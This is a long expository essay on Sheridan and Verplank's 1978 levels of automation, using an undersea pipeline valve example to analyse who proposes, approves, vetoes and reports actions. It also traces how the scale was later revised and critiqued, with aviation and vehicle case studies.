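In 2000, Sheridan wrote that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that in 2018 he denied ever intending the levels as "a prescription for designing automation". Both statements agree with the title and the footnote, but they are weaker evidence of what he and Verplank intended because he made them decades after the table, when it already had critics.

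The table can help a designer see the choices, but Tsamados and colleagues note the lack of proper guidance on applying it in different settings. Suppose a burst pipe has to be shut within ten seconds. With the sound link and the operator described above, a message, a decision and a reply take 19 seconds, so the operator could neither approve the action at level five nor veto it at level six in time. Levels one to four are no faster. That leaves level seven and above, unless the designer can find a faster link or give the operator an easier decision. The table lists the options, but the designer still needs to know how long the link takes, how much damage a leak would do, and how much harm closing the valve by mistake would cause.

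## Why do the levels turn on who proposes, who decides and who may veto?

Engineers could run the arm beside the pipeline valve at level five, six or seven with the same motors and sensors. At each level, the computer would detect the same drop in pressure, select the same action and turn the handle in the same way. It would wait for approval at level five, allow time for a veto at level six, and act without waiting at level seven. These levels therefore describe who has the authority to start or stop an action.

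### Ability, machinery and authority

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that compared the abilities of people and machines in eleven statements (de Winter and Dodou, 2011, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*). People appeared to be better at six things, including detecting faint signals, improvising and exercising judgement. The machines of the time appeared to be better at five, including responding quickly, applying force smoothly and repeating routine tasks. A designer who took the list literally would automate whatever the machine did better and leave the rest to the operator.

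For the valve, this means the arm should turn the handle and the operator should judge whether the valve needs closing. But the list does not specify whether the arm may start before the operator has finished judging, or what it should do if the operator never answers.

Comparisons of ability also go out of date. Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, judged that sensors and computers had since overtaken people in many of the abilities on the human side of the list. If a computer becomes better than the operator at recognising a leak, that job goes to the computer under the list. A company might still want the operator to approve the closure, because the operator will have to answer for the consequences.

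Fitts paid some attention to authority. In his report he looked for a general way of "dividing responsibility between men and machines", and he recognised that costs, training and maintaining skills might matter too. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a broad theory of what gets automated, not as a procedure for design. They also quote Sheridan's complaint in 2000 that many engineers had treated the list as a kind of gospel, much as he thought people had taken his own levels too seriously.

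James Bright's *Automation and Management* (1958) graded the machinery itself. Samothrakis (2018), in *Viewpoint*, gives Bright's 17 levels in modernised wording. They range from the bare hand to a machine that anticipates what action is needed and adjusts to provide it. A remote-controlled power tool is at level 7, a machine that changes its speed or position in response to a measurement is at level 12, and one that corrects its performance while operating is at level 16. The force loop that holds a probe against a pipe fits level 16 whether the operator approved the probe's path beforehand or heard about it a day later.

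Johnson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of autonomy that help explain the difference. Self-sufficiency is the ability to work without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. Bright's scale mostly grades self-sufficiency. At level six of the 1978 table, a machine can do the whole task by itself, but a person still directs it. An engineer who knows that the arm can close the valve without help still has to decide when to let it do so.

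Proposing is also a form of authority. Johnson and colleagues point out that whoever collects the options may be able to filter them, and the person choosing may have no other way to learn about them. At level two, the operator chooses what to do with the valve, but if the computer leaves "close it halfway" off the list, an operator who relies on the list will never consider it.

### Why choose authority?

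A diagram by Sheridan and Verplank, which Brooks and Sheridan adapted, shows how much of the load the person and the computer each carry, from purely manual control to a fully autonomous computer. The ten levels could also have been graded by load. In 1978, Sheridan and his colleagues explained why a person and a computer should work together, but their reasons for grading that work by authority have to be inferred.

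Caution is the best-documented reason for keeping a person involved. In 1978 the MIT group argued for supervised undersea work partly because fully autonomous robots were not available and failures were costly. Caution explains why a designer would want intermediate levels, but not why those levels are defined by who may approve or veto the work instead of how much of it the person and the machine each do.

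Slow communication was a reason to put a computer on the vehicle. Brooks and Sheridan thought that a vehicle with an instantaneous link would need very little autonomy. But a slow link is a poor reason to add approvals, because each one has to cross it. In Johnson and colleagues' drawing of level six, five messages pass between the operator and the computer before the arm starts. If the computer is on the vehicle and each message takes two seconds, the exchange takes ten seconds plus the operator's thinking time, while a direct order takes two seconds. Someone who cared only about the delay would give one order and leave the rest to the vehicle, or put the computer that makes proposals on the ship.

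The comparison between a supervisor and a subordinate fits the wording of the table much better. Imagine an assistant who has to replace an office printer. The assistant might:

- list the models available (level two)
- recommend one (level three)
- place the order once the manager approves (level five)
- announce that the order will go out on Friday unless the manager objects (level six)
- buy the printer and tell the manager afterwards (level seven)
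- mention the purchase only if the manager asks (level eight).

Ferrell and Sheridan had used this comparison since 1967, so it was available when Sheridan and Verplank wrote the table. Johnson and colleagues also see a supervisor's role in the table, because the person starts the activity and has an implied duty to monitor it. The comparison fails at level ten, where the computer decides whether to do the job at all, which few managers would accept from an assistant. A designer could also arrive at "approve" and "tell" just by thinking about the buttons and messages on a control panel. The most likely explanation is that caution made the intermediate levels useful and the supervisor's role suggested how to describe them.

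Approval also lets operators apply criteria they find hard to state in advance. In his later essay on the history of man-machine systems, Sheridan suggested that the last job left to people might be deciding what is good and what is not, and noted how hard it is to get supervisors to state their criteria exactly. An operator may be unable to write a rule for every case in which closing the valve would be unacceptable, but may recognise such a case when the computer proposes closing it.

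### What silence means

Later writers call level five management by consent and level six management by exception. If the operator does not respond, the computer does not act at level five but does at level six.

An operator may be silent because they agree, are still thinking, have not seen the message, or sent a veto that never arrived. The computer cannot tell these cases apart. It treats silence as refusal at level five and as permission at level six, so each rule will sometimes be wrong. The designer has to choose the rule whose errors would do less harm.

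Suppose that the computer is right nine times out of ten when it proposes closing the valve. Leaving a real leak unattended costs $50,000, and closing the valve needlessly costs $20,000. If the operator is away, the expected losses are:

- level five: 0.9 × $50,000 = $45,000
- level six: 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000

Level six is much better here. But if the pipe carries cooling water to a plant and a needless closure costs $1 million, the expected loss at level six rises to $100,000, and level five is better. The computer is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone does not determine which level is better.

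Level six also requires fewer replies. If the computer makes 20 proposals in a shift and the operator rejects one, the operator sends 19 approvals and one refusal at level five, but only one veto at level six. The operator still has to read all 20 proposals to find the bad one. If they stop reading at level six, the work continues and nothing reminds them. At level five, the work stops until they respond, although they can still approve without reading.

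### When a veto comes too late

A veto is useful only if it arrives before the action starts. Suppose that sound takes two seconds each way and the operator needs six seconds to judge a proposal. If the computer on the vehicle sends its proposal and starts a timer, events unfold like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The computer announces that it will close the valve |
| 2 s | The message reaches the operator |
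| 8 s | The operator decides to stop the action and sends a veto |
| 10 s | The veto reaches the vehicle |

A veto window of less than ten seconds therefore gives the operator no effective veto. In general, if D is the round-trip delay and J is the time the operator needs to judge, the window W has to satisfy:

W ≥ D + J

If the operator also needs a new picture that takes eight seconds to send, the minimum rises from 10 to 18 seconds.

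An average judging time can be misleading. Suppose half of the decisions take four seconds, half take eight, and the rest of the response always takes another four. A ten-second window is long enough for the average decision, which takes six seconds, but too short for the slower half, which need twelve in all. Sheridan wrote in 2014 that some people take much longer than average to understand a situation and act correctly, especially under stress. He advised pilots and air traffic controllers to know how much time they would need to take back direct control.

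The operator also has to notice the message. Suppose they are supervising several vehicles, have no alarm, and look at this one once a minute. With a 20-second window, they must see the message within ten seconds of its arrival to have time to veto, and they have a one in six chance of doing so. The window would have to be 70 seconds to guarantee that they could veto in time.

A window long enough to give the operator a real chance to object may remove any gain in speed. At level five, an attentive operator who takes six seconds to approve can have the arm moving after ten seconds. At level six with a ten-second window, the arm starts at the same moment. A shorter window makes the arm start sooner but takes away the operator's chance to object. The system is then at level seven in practice, except that the operator gets a warning. A designer could offer both an approval button and a veto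 button, so that an attentive operator would not have to wait for a long window to end.

The same problem arises when automation takes over from a person. Sheridan considered cases in which a person must act within a definite time but is too busy to do so. He thought the automation should then take control, if only to give the person time to recover. But he questioned whether designers could define such situations well, and asked how long the automation should wait.

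### If the operator is away or the link fails

When nobody can answer, what happens to the valve depends on the level. The table covers a case where the computer and its timer are on the vehicle and the valve should be closed if the pressure has really dropped.

| Level | The operator is away | The link fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody notices the drop, and the valve stays open | The operator cannot send an order, and the valve stays open |
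| 2 and 3 | The options wait on the screen, and the valve stays open | The options never arrive, and the valve stays open |
| 4 and 5 | The computer's choice waits for an answer, and the valve stays open | No order or approval can arrive, and the valve stays open |
| 6 | The arm closes the valve when the window ends | The arm closes the valve, although the operator had no chance to object |
| 7 | The arm closes the valve, and a report waits for the operator | The arm closes the valve, but the report does not get through |
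| 8 | The arm closes the valve, and nobody asks about it | The arm closes the valve, and the operator cannot ask about it |
| 9 | The arm closes the valve, and the computer may leave a report | The arm closes the valve, and no report gets through |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to close the valve and whether to leave a report | The computer decides whether to close the valve, and no report gets through |

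The outcome at level six depends on where the timer is. If the timer is on the ship and the link fails, the order to close the valve never reaches the vehicle, so the valve stays open as it would at level five.

Designers can also make the vehicle wait for an acknowledgement before it starts the timer. If none arrives, the vehicle could switch to level five and leave the valve alone, or close it if a leak would be worse. But an acknowledgement from the ship's computer shows only that the message arrived. To confirm that the operator has read it, the system needs a reply from the operator, and replying brings back much of the work level six was meant to save.

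At levels nine and ten, a broken link is harder to detect because an operator who hears nothing cannot tell whether the computer has decided not to report or has lost contact. A regular signal confirming only that the link works would let the operator tell which has happened, without giving any information about the valve.

### Why the upper levels turn on reporting

From level seven upwards, the operator can still reverse an action, change the computer's instructions or take over before the next action, but only if they know what has happened. Suppose oil standing in the closed pipe thickens and blocks it after eight hours. A report within an hour gives the operator time to reopen the valve, but a report the next day comes too late.

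Reports also allow the operator to learn. Suppose a faulty sensor causes one needless closure a week. An operator who receives every report might suspect the sensor after the second closure and replace it. At level eight, an operator who asks for a history every four weeks would not see the pattern until the fourth. At level nine, the computer might treat each closure as routine and never mention it. The computer uses the same faulty sensor to choose the action and to decide whether to report it, so it may leave out the cases the operator most needs to see.

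Selective reporting can still be justified. If the computer makes 500 tiny adjustments a day, reporting each one would hide the few that matter. The operator could set the rules for what to report and inspect a complete record when necessary. The computer would then filter the messages without controlling what the operator can find out.

Two sources on automation outside undersea work support this concern with reporting. *A Philosophy of Automation* (1983), a paper on aircraft, argued that commanders should keep control of critical decisions and should not be left uncertain about what an automatic system is doing. Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991), in *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors*, argued that people can carry responsibility only if they have the authority to act and the knowledge and skill to do so properly. By this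 standard, an operator who has the right to reopen the valve but does not know it is closed cannot be responsible for leaving it closed.

"Informs the human" is an incomplete specification, because the designer also has to consider whether the person will notice the message, understand it and have time to use it. The crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013, which Sheridan discusses, shows why. During the descent, a pilot's actions put the automatic throttle into a mode in which it did not control the airspeed, and none of the three people monitoring the flight noticed the change. The aircraft became too slow, and its main landing gear and rear fuselage struck a seawall. The accident had other causes, including workload and fatigue.

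### Was the table a response to alienation?

Sheridan's interest in authority and reporting also fits his concern that automation could alienate people from their work. In 1980, two years after the table, he published "Computer Control and Human Alienation" in MIT's *Technology Review*. He later recalled that it described users who did not quite trust a computer because they did not understand how it worked or why it was doing something, and who sometimes expected it to know more than it did.

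His essay on man-machine systems, which dates from the late 1980s, lists six forms of alienation in workers who supervise telerobots:

- They lose physical contact with the product.
- Their jobs change, and they may lose skills and part of their identity.
- They do not understand what the machine will do next, which makes them anxious.
- They feel dependent on the machine and inferior to it.
- They feel that the machine is enslaving them.
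- They stop taking responsibility for what it does.

In his short piece on automation, Sheridan added other causes and effects, including unemployment, isolation from other people, and workers' loss of control as management becomes more centralised. He also listed what makes a machine trustworthy, including reliability, familiarity and an explanation of what it is going to do.

The table deals with some of these problems. At level six the computer tells the operator what it intends to do, and at level seven it tells them what it has done. Level five gives the operator a definite responsibility by requiring their approval, although someone who approves everything automatically may have given up that responsibility in practice. But the table does not remedy the loss of contact with the product, since the operator works at a distance at every level, and it does not deal with unemployment or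 isolation.

The dates also make it doubtful that concern about alienation shaped the original table. The evidence of Sheridan's concern comes from 1980 onwards, and the abstract of the 1978 report is about vehicles, tasks and control, not job satisfaction. He may have had the concern by 1978, but his later writing is not evidence that it shaped the table.

The connection is much clearer from 1983. According to Martin and colleagues, Sheridan and others presented a paper that year on adapting automation to people, culture and society. They used a scale of "degrees of assistance" to discuss how far automation should go. In 1984 Sheridan surveyed 20 experts on how to create good working conditions for operators, to find out how the views of specialists in the social effects of automation differed from those of specialists in man-machine systems.

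The essay from the late 1980s follows its discussion of alienation with a shorter scale for how far to let the telerobot go. This scale has only six steps, but it keeps approval, the chance to object, and reporting. In the last three steps, the machine decides and acts by itself, and the steps differ in what it reports and whether it ignores the person.

Sheridan's proposed remedies went beyond choosing a level on the scale to include educating workers and involving them in decisions about introducing these machines and how to use them afterwards. The 1978 table shows who can approve closing a valve, but not who chooses the operator's level of automation. If managers choose level eight without consulting the operators, the operators have lost some control before the computer makes any decisions.

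## Do the ten levels form a single scale?

For the valve, the step from level seven to level eight changes only the reporting, while the step from five to six changes what happens if the operator doesn't respond. These changes are so different that the level numbers may not measure a single quantity.

### What changes at each step

Six variables are enough to describe the ten levels:

- which options the computer offers: none, several, several with one recommended, or only one
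- who selects an option
- who starts the action
- whether the operator must approve the action, can veto it, or can do neither
- whether the computer reports always, on request, or when it chooses
- who decides whether to do anything at all.

With the 1978 wording, they change like this:

| Step | Variable | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Options | The computer finds them |
| 2 to 3 | Options | The computer recommends one |
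| 3 to 4 | Options, selection | The computer selects one, and the operator can only accept or refuse it |
| 4 to 5 | Start | The computer starts the arm once the operator approves |
| 5 to 6 | Consent | The operator's silence now allows the action |
| 6 to 7 | Consent, reporting | The operator loses the veto, and the message comes after the action instead of before it |
| 7 to 8 | Reporting | The computer reports only if the operator asks |
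| 8 to 9 | Reporting | The computer decides what to report |
| 9 to 10 | Decision to act | The computer decides whether the job needs doing |

No variable changes at every step. The options change between levels one and four, the operator's consent between five and seven, and the reporting between six and nine. The table is therefore more like several short scales than one long one.

The table also contains only a few of the possible arrangements. The variables have 4, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 2 values, which makes 288 combinations. Many are pointless, since an operator who selects and starts an action has no use for a veto. But even if only one in twenty made sense, there would be about 14, more than the table's ten.

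### Testing the order

One arrangement clearly gives the computer more authority than another if the computer has at least as much authority on every variable and more on at least one. Each step up the ten levels meets this test if the designer changes only what the table describes.

The 1978 descriptions do not mention reports at level five, so a computer designed to that level might never confirm that it has closed a valve. If the designer moves the system to level seven, the operator loses the right to approve the action but gains a report. Whether the computer now has more authority depends on how much the approval and the report each matter.

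A higher level also need not give better results. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a simulation of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant. Working at level five, six or seven, the computer and a simulated operator had to shut off the coolant flow in a pipe. Level six gave the shortest expected time, but level seven gave the lowest mental workload.

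### Why the steps may not be equal

The ten levels are at best an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. The finishing places in a race are ordinal because the gap between third and fourth place may be a second or an hour. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences in the numbers mean equal differences in the thing measured.

Suppose the computer reports 200 drops in pressure a year, and the operator misses 20 of the messages. Moving from level two to level three adds a recommendation, but in those 20 cases the operator misses it too and the valve still stays open. Moving from level five to level six makes the arm close the valve in all 20 cases.

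A different operator might read every message but tend to follow recommendations, and so choose differently in 30 of the 200 cases at level three. If this operator always has time to veto any action they would not have approved, moving from level five to level six changes none of the outcomes. The size of a step therefore depends on the operator and the task as well as the level.

Averaging the levels is misleading because the scale is ordinal, so any numbers in the right order would work equally well. A machine with one decision at level one and another at level nine averages five, as does a machine with both decisions at level five. If the top two levels were numbered 20 and 21 instead of nine and ten, the first machine's average would be 10.5 and the second's would still be five.

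### A level between six and seven

The step from level six to level seven removes the veto and delays the message until after the action. An intermediate level is therefore possible, in which the computer announces an action and starts it without waiting. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, calls this level 6.5 and credits it to a 1997 paper he wrote with Neville Moray and Makoto Itoh. It is for emergencies in which an automatic action is essential for safety but might confuse the person if it came without notice. The new level lies between six and seven, but not necessarily halfway.

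Inagaki illustrates the difference with examples from transport. If an Airbus A350 suddenly loses cabin pressure, the computer warns the pilots and counts down from ten. It then begins an emergency descent unless they cancel the warning or take manual control, which is level six. There is no time for a countdown when a delay of two or three seconds would be disastrous, so the Japanese train protection system ATS-P operates at level 6.5. If a train seems likely to pass a stop signal, the system sounds an alarm and applies the emergency brake at the same time. Some cars brake automatically and display a message only after they have stopped, which is level seven.

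The train driver has no more power to prevent the braking than at level seven, but knows why the train is slowing down. The difference between the two levels is small, though. When one engine of a Boeing 777 loses thrust during takeoff, a computer moves the rudder to keep the aircraft straight, and the pilots' pedals move too. Inagaki puts this at level seven, although the pilots can feel the correction as it happens.

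### Aircraft warnings

The same scale can be used to compare warning systems. TCAS, a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, tells pilots to climb or descend but cannot carry out the manoeuvre. Inagaki puts it at level four, because pilots may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong.

In practice, pilots have less freedom than this suggests. TCAS coordinates its advice to the two aircraft, so a pilot who does the opposite of what it advises may fly into the other aircraft's path. Two aircraft collided this way over southern Germany in July 2002, when one crew descended as TCAS advised and the other descended even though TCAS had told it to climb.

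Auto-GCAS, a system for combat aircraft, can change level within seconds. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot responds strongly enough, the system does nothing more and stays at level four. If not, it takes control and pulls up by itself, which Inagaki classifies as level six. The description of level six fits only approximately, because the pilot prevents the automatic action by flying the manoeuvre, not by vetoing it.

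### When an engine fails during takeoff

The best level can also change during a single takeoff. Every takeoff has a decision speed, called V1, by which the pilot must start braking if the aircraft is to stop. If an engine fails, the rule is to stop unless the aircraft has already reached V1, in which case the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. According to Inagaki, the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to stop. An aircraft moving at 70 metres per second travels 140 metres in two seconds.

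He built a probability model in which the alert can be false, the pilot can misjudge it or hesitate, and the cost of a wrong or late decision depends on the situation. By comparing the expected losses, he proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority:

- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate because they cannot tell whether the engine has really failed.
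- Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

For example, suppose that the pilot decides wrongly in 2% of cases and the computer in 4%, and that all errors are equally harmful. Far below V1, a short hesitation does little harm, so the pilot is the better choice. If the pilot hesitates too long in another 5% of cases close to V1, the pilot's failure rate there rises to 7%, and the computer becomes the better choice.

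Pilots sometimes misinterpret the alert "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. A message that describes a problem without proposing a response fits level one, so this change would raise the alert to level four while leaving the decision with the pilot. In experiments, decisions were less accurate with the clearer message alone than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

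### Arrangements the list leaves out

None of the ten levels lets the computer veto the operator. Suppose the operator orders the arm to open a valve, and the computer blocks the command because the pressure difference across the valve is too large. This reverses the roles at level six, where the computer selects the action and the operator can block it. Devices that block an operator's command are common. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a jet's reverse thrusters, which pilots can engage only when a landing-gear sensor shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

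Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analysed a car that detects when its driver is about to move into the path of a faster vehicle. The car can sound a warning. It can also make the steering wheel stiffer, which the driver can overcome with more force ("soft protection"), or ignore the driver's steering for a while ("hard protection"). If the errors in detecting the lane change and the danger are independent, the chance of preventing an accident is:

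P(prevented) = P(detects the lane change) × P(recognises the danger) × P(driver gives up)

With hard protection, the last term is effectively 1, because the driver has no choice.

Suppose the computer detects 95% of lane changes and recognises 95% of dangers. Drivers abandon the lane change 70% of the time after a warning and 90% of the time when the wheel stiffens (soft protection). If ten out of 1,000 lane changes would cause an accident, the warning prevents about six of them, soft protection eight and hard protection nine.

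But if the computer also wrongly detects danger in 5% of the safe lane changes, it will respond to about 47 of them. Hard protection blocks all 47, while the driver can override soft protection or ignore a warning.

Inagaki and Sheridan also report driving simulator experiments in which the computer made no errors. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to let the car block a lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

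The list also doesn't distinguish between actions the operator can undo and those they cannot. Suppose the arm closes the valve at once, and the operator can reopen it within an hour without lasting harm. This is level seven, yet the operator has almost as much control over the valve as they would with a ten-second veto window, and a real leak stops ten seconds sooner. If the arm cut the pipe instead, the level would still be seven, but the operator could not undo the damage.

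### Authority over what?

Two computers can have the same authority over very different things. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, explains this with an assistant who arranges a business trip. The assistant's independence depends on three things:

- **Authority:** whether the assistant needs approval for each decision or can simply hand over the tickets.
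- **Breadth of task:** whether the instruction is "Get me to LAX on Monday" or a detailed request for a certain kind of flight, a car and a hotel.
- **Resources:** whether the assistant can spend $5,000 without permission or only $100.

Miller argues that Sheridan's levels describe authority but give little information about what the person and the computer are each doing. For example, one undersea vehicle might tilt its camera to keep a pipe in view, while another searches an oil field for leaks and can close any of 40 valves. Even if both are at level seven, an error by the first may spoil a few pictures, while an error by the second may stop production across the field. A company could reasonably allow level nine for the camera and require level five for the valves.

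As with the valve, authority can vary within one task. For example, suppose an uncrewed aircraft has to fly over a target and photograph it. The computer might need approval to take off, have full authority to choose the route, and only recommend how to take the photographs.

Miller proposed seven kinds of authority, from none to full. One of them, "monitor", is missing from the ten levels. In this arrangement, the person plans and carries out the work while the computer watches and offers criticism or improvements. The computer contributes judgement without finding the options, proposing the original action or taking over any of the work.

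Adding breadth and resources makes comparisons fairer but does not produce a single scale. By Miller's definition, the level of automation rises if authority, breadth or resources increase. If a designer lets a vehicle close 40 valves instead of one but now requires approval for each closure, the vehicle has more resources and less authority. The definition does not show whether the level of automation has gone up or down.

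### Does more automation mean less human control?

Shneiderman objects to putting human control and automation at opposite ends of a line, because designers who accept this think they must give up one to get more of the other. He notes that one of his own textbooks printed such a line. He replaced it with a chart that has a separate axis for each, so a design can be high on both.

One of his examples is a pump that gives pain medicine to hospital patients. A simple drip that delivers a fixed dose has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that adjusts the dose using body sensors has more automation, but the sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. Giving the patient a trigger solves this problem, provided that the pump limits the total dose and blocks another dose for six to ten minutes. His preferred design combines the trigger with automatic dose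 calculations, explanations for the patient, and a hospital centre that monitors the pumps.

He does not think every design should be high on both axes. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, and pianists usually want to make the music themselves.

The best reply to his objection is that the 1978 table describes authority over one decision, and a person can keep control of the whole task by other means. With a phone camera, the user decides what to photograph and when to press the button, while the computer adjusts the aperture and compensates for shaking hands. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the screen to correct the focus. The user has a lot of control because they make the decisions they care about and can override some of the others. For each decision, the trade-off between human control and automation often remains,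 because the computer either needs approval to act or does not.

People can also give their approval in advance. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, when an alarm warned that it was about to hit the ground. The pilots pulled up and applied maximum thrust, but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that a computer should be allowed to retract the brakes in this situation if the operator has approved such life-saving actions beforehand. The computer would act without asking at that moment, but it would be helping the pilots climb, as they were already trying to do.

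This reply works for the original table but not for the common practice of giving a whole machine one level. The reply also depends on people understanding what they have handed over. Shneiderman criticises the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic flight control system, which the user manual did not describe. The pilots had not learned how to switch it off, so they could not have controlled it by approving its actions in advance.

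His own chart is also limited in practice because neither axis has units. A designer can place a camera high on both axes, but cannot use the chart to calculate how much control the user gains or loses when an automatic feature is added. That calculation would need objective measures of control and autonomy, which the chart's author lists as work still to do.

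## How did the scale change, and why did it become the standard reference?

Most people who rate a machine's automation from one to ten use a later version of the 1978 scale. Sheridan reworded the scale several times, and some of the changes altered what the levels mean. The version people usually cite comes from the journal article *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

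### The later versions

In the late 1980s, Sheridan wrote a six-step scale for telerobots. His 1992 book listed ten levels, each reduced to a line or two. Inagaki reprints that list and calls it a simplified version of the original. The 2000 list closely follows the 1992 one. In 2014, Sheridan published a nine-level version in an air traffic safety magazine.

| Level | 1978 | 1992 and 2000 | 2014 | Does the meaning change? |
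|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides, and the computer carries out the order | The person does everything | The person does everything | Yes |
| 2 | The computer helps to find the options | The computer offers a complete set of options | The computer suggests many options | Slightly |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option | The computer narrows the options to a few | The computer puts the options in order of priority | Yes |
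| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option | The computer recommends one option | Slightly |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The same | The same | No |
| 6 | The computer gives the person plenty of time to stop the action | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action | A limited time to veto | Yes |
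| 7 | The computer acts, then reports | The same | The same | No |
| 8 | The computer acts, and reports if asked | The same | The same | No |
| 9 | The computer acts and decides what to report | The computer acts and decides whether to report | The computer acts and ignores the person | Yes |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to act and whether to report | The computer decides everything and ignores the person | No such level | Yes |

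The new level one leaves out supervisory control, the subject of the 1978 report. An operator who started Brooks's nut-removal program was at level one in 1978, but in the later lists the computer gives no help at that level. The program also does not fit level two, where the computer offers options, or level five, where it makes a suggestion for the person to approve. The standard list therefore has no level for the simplest form of supervisory control. An arm that an operator works with switches, which had no place in the 1978 table, is now at level one.

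Not every later version includes this change. In PetroWiki's eight-level version, the machine still carries out the operation at level one. Two engineers using different versions could therefore both put a system at level one but disagree about whether it contains a computer.

Levels three and four also changed. Suppose the computer lists the three things the arm could do to the valve and recommends closing it fully. On the 1978 scale, this was level three. On the 2000 list, offering every option fits level two and recommending one fits level four, so a researcher could reasonably choose either.

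At level six, the original wording gave the operator "plenty of time to stop it", while the later wording only limits the time for a veto. If an operator needs ten seconds to receive a message, judge it and send a veto, a five-second window fits the later description but not the original. A handbook chapter on collaboration between people and automation puts the Patriot missile system at level six because the operator has about 15 seconds to veto a launch. According to the chapter, the system accidentally killed three NATO airmen because operators could not tell within that time that the targets were friendly aircraft. The 15-second window fits the later description, but it did not give those operators plenty of time.

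The 1992 and 2000 versions of level ten no longer include the possibility that the computer reports to the human. Their wording, in which the computer "decides everything", also makes the level sound as if it covers every decision instead of one.

At the top level of the nine-level version from 2014, the computer "chooses a method", which suggests that someone else may have chosen the task. This version also has no level at which the computer decides whether to report its actions, which is level nine in the 2000 list. Its own level nine describes a computer that ignores the person, so a level number means little unless the writer also names the version.

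The conjunctions also changed between the 1992 and 2000 lists. The 1992 list is one long sentence, in which the computer offers a complete set of options "and" narrows them down. The 2000 list has "or" instead. With "and", an operator at level three might see all the options before the computer narrows them, but with "or" they might see only the few that remain. Between levels seven and eight, the 1992 list has "or" and the 2000 list has "and". Read literally, the 2000 version means that the computer always informs the person and also informs them only if asked. Readers still understand the list, but they have to treat the lines as separate levels and ignore the grammar.

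### What the single lines left out

The condensed list dropped the original table's column for the person and the arrows linking it to the computer's column. Johnson and colleagues point out that the condensed list focuses on the computer alone. At level six, for example, it has one line about the time allowed for a veto and does not mention the operator's requests for options and a selection.

In their drawing of level six, Johnson and colleagues use solid arrows for exchanges that make the next step possible, such as approval, and dashed arrows for those that are useful but optional, such as asking the computer afterwards what it did. The arm can close the valve without that optional exchange, but the operator may need it to plan the next job. A one-line description of the level doesn't show which exchanges are essential.

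They then extended the drawing to show what information the operator and the computer need from each other. The operator needs the computer's reasons and level of confidence before approving an action, and the computer needs the operator's preferences before selecting one. These additions were not in the 1978 table, but the two columns made them easy to add.

The details the scale leaves out can separate a good design from a bad one. One control panel might display "Close the valve?" with two buttons. Another might also show how the pressure has fallen, the computer's evidence for a leak, and its estimate of how likely a leak is. Both are at level five, but only the second gives the operator a basis for judging the proposal instead of simply trusting the computer or refusing.

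The original title's limit to a single decision also disappeared. The later lists have general titles such as "Levels of automation", so a reader has no reason to suspect that a machine might be at several levels at once. Johnson and colleagues note that people who reprint the list often label its ends "low" and "high", which makes it look even more like a measuring scale.

A post on a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society forum, *Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation?*, complains that the community adopted a "very clean, tidy version" of these ideas that is not really in the early reports by Fitts and Sheridan. That criticism is fair for the 1978 report, though Sheridan himself did much of the tidying.

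### Why the 2000 paper needed a scale

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers an "objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. They divided a system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. They used Sheridan's existing scale to describe the extent of automation.

A machine could then have a different level at each stage. On the pipeline, sensors might measure the pressure without help, and a computer might predict how it will change. The operator might choose what to do from a short list, and the arm might then turn the valve by itself. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, says the paper clarified that the levels apply to perception and action as well as decisions.

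The levels suit some stages better than others. Inagaki puts an expert system that lists several possible diagnoses at level two or three, and one that shows only the most likely one at level four. The levels fit these systems because a computer can propose a diagnosis. He also describes aircraft that delay the fire bell if an engine catches fire during takeoff, perhaps until the aircraft reaches 400 feet, but he does not assign this example a level. Here the computer is filtering information, and the pilots cannot approve or veto the delay because they have not heard the alarm.

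The 2000 paper improved on earlier practice by discouraging designers from giving a whole machine one level, but it created a new problem because it also applied a scale for decisions to work that involves no proposal or approval.

### Citations and mistakes

By May 2017, the 2000 paper had 2,211 citations, about three times as many as the 1978 report. The paper averaged about 130 citations a year over 17 years, compared with about 19 a year over almost 39 years for the report. Some of the paper's citations must be for the four stages rather than the ten levels, so the figures do not measure the popularity of the scale alone.

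Later works tend to quote newer versions of the scale rather than the original. Inagaki credits the 1978 report with the idea but takes the wording from the 1992 book, and Cummings takes hers from the 2000 paper. Johnson and colleagues also reprint the 2000 list, but they compare it with the original.

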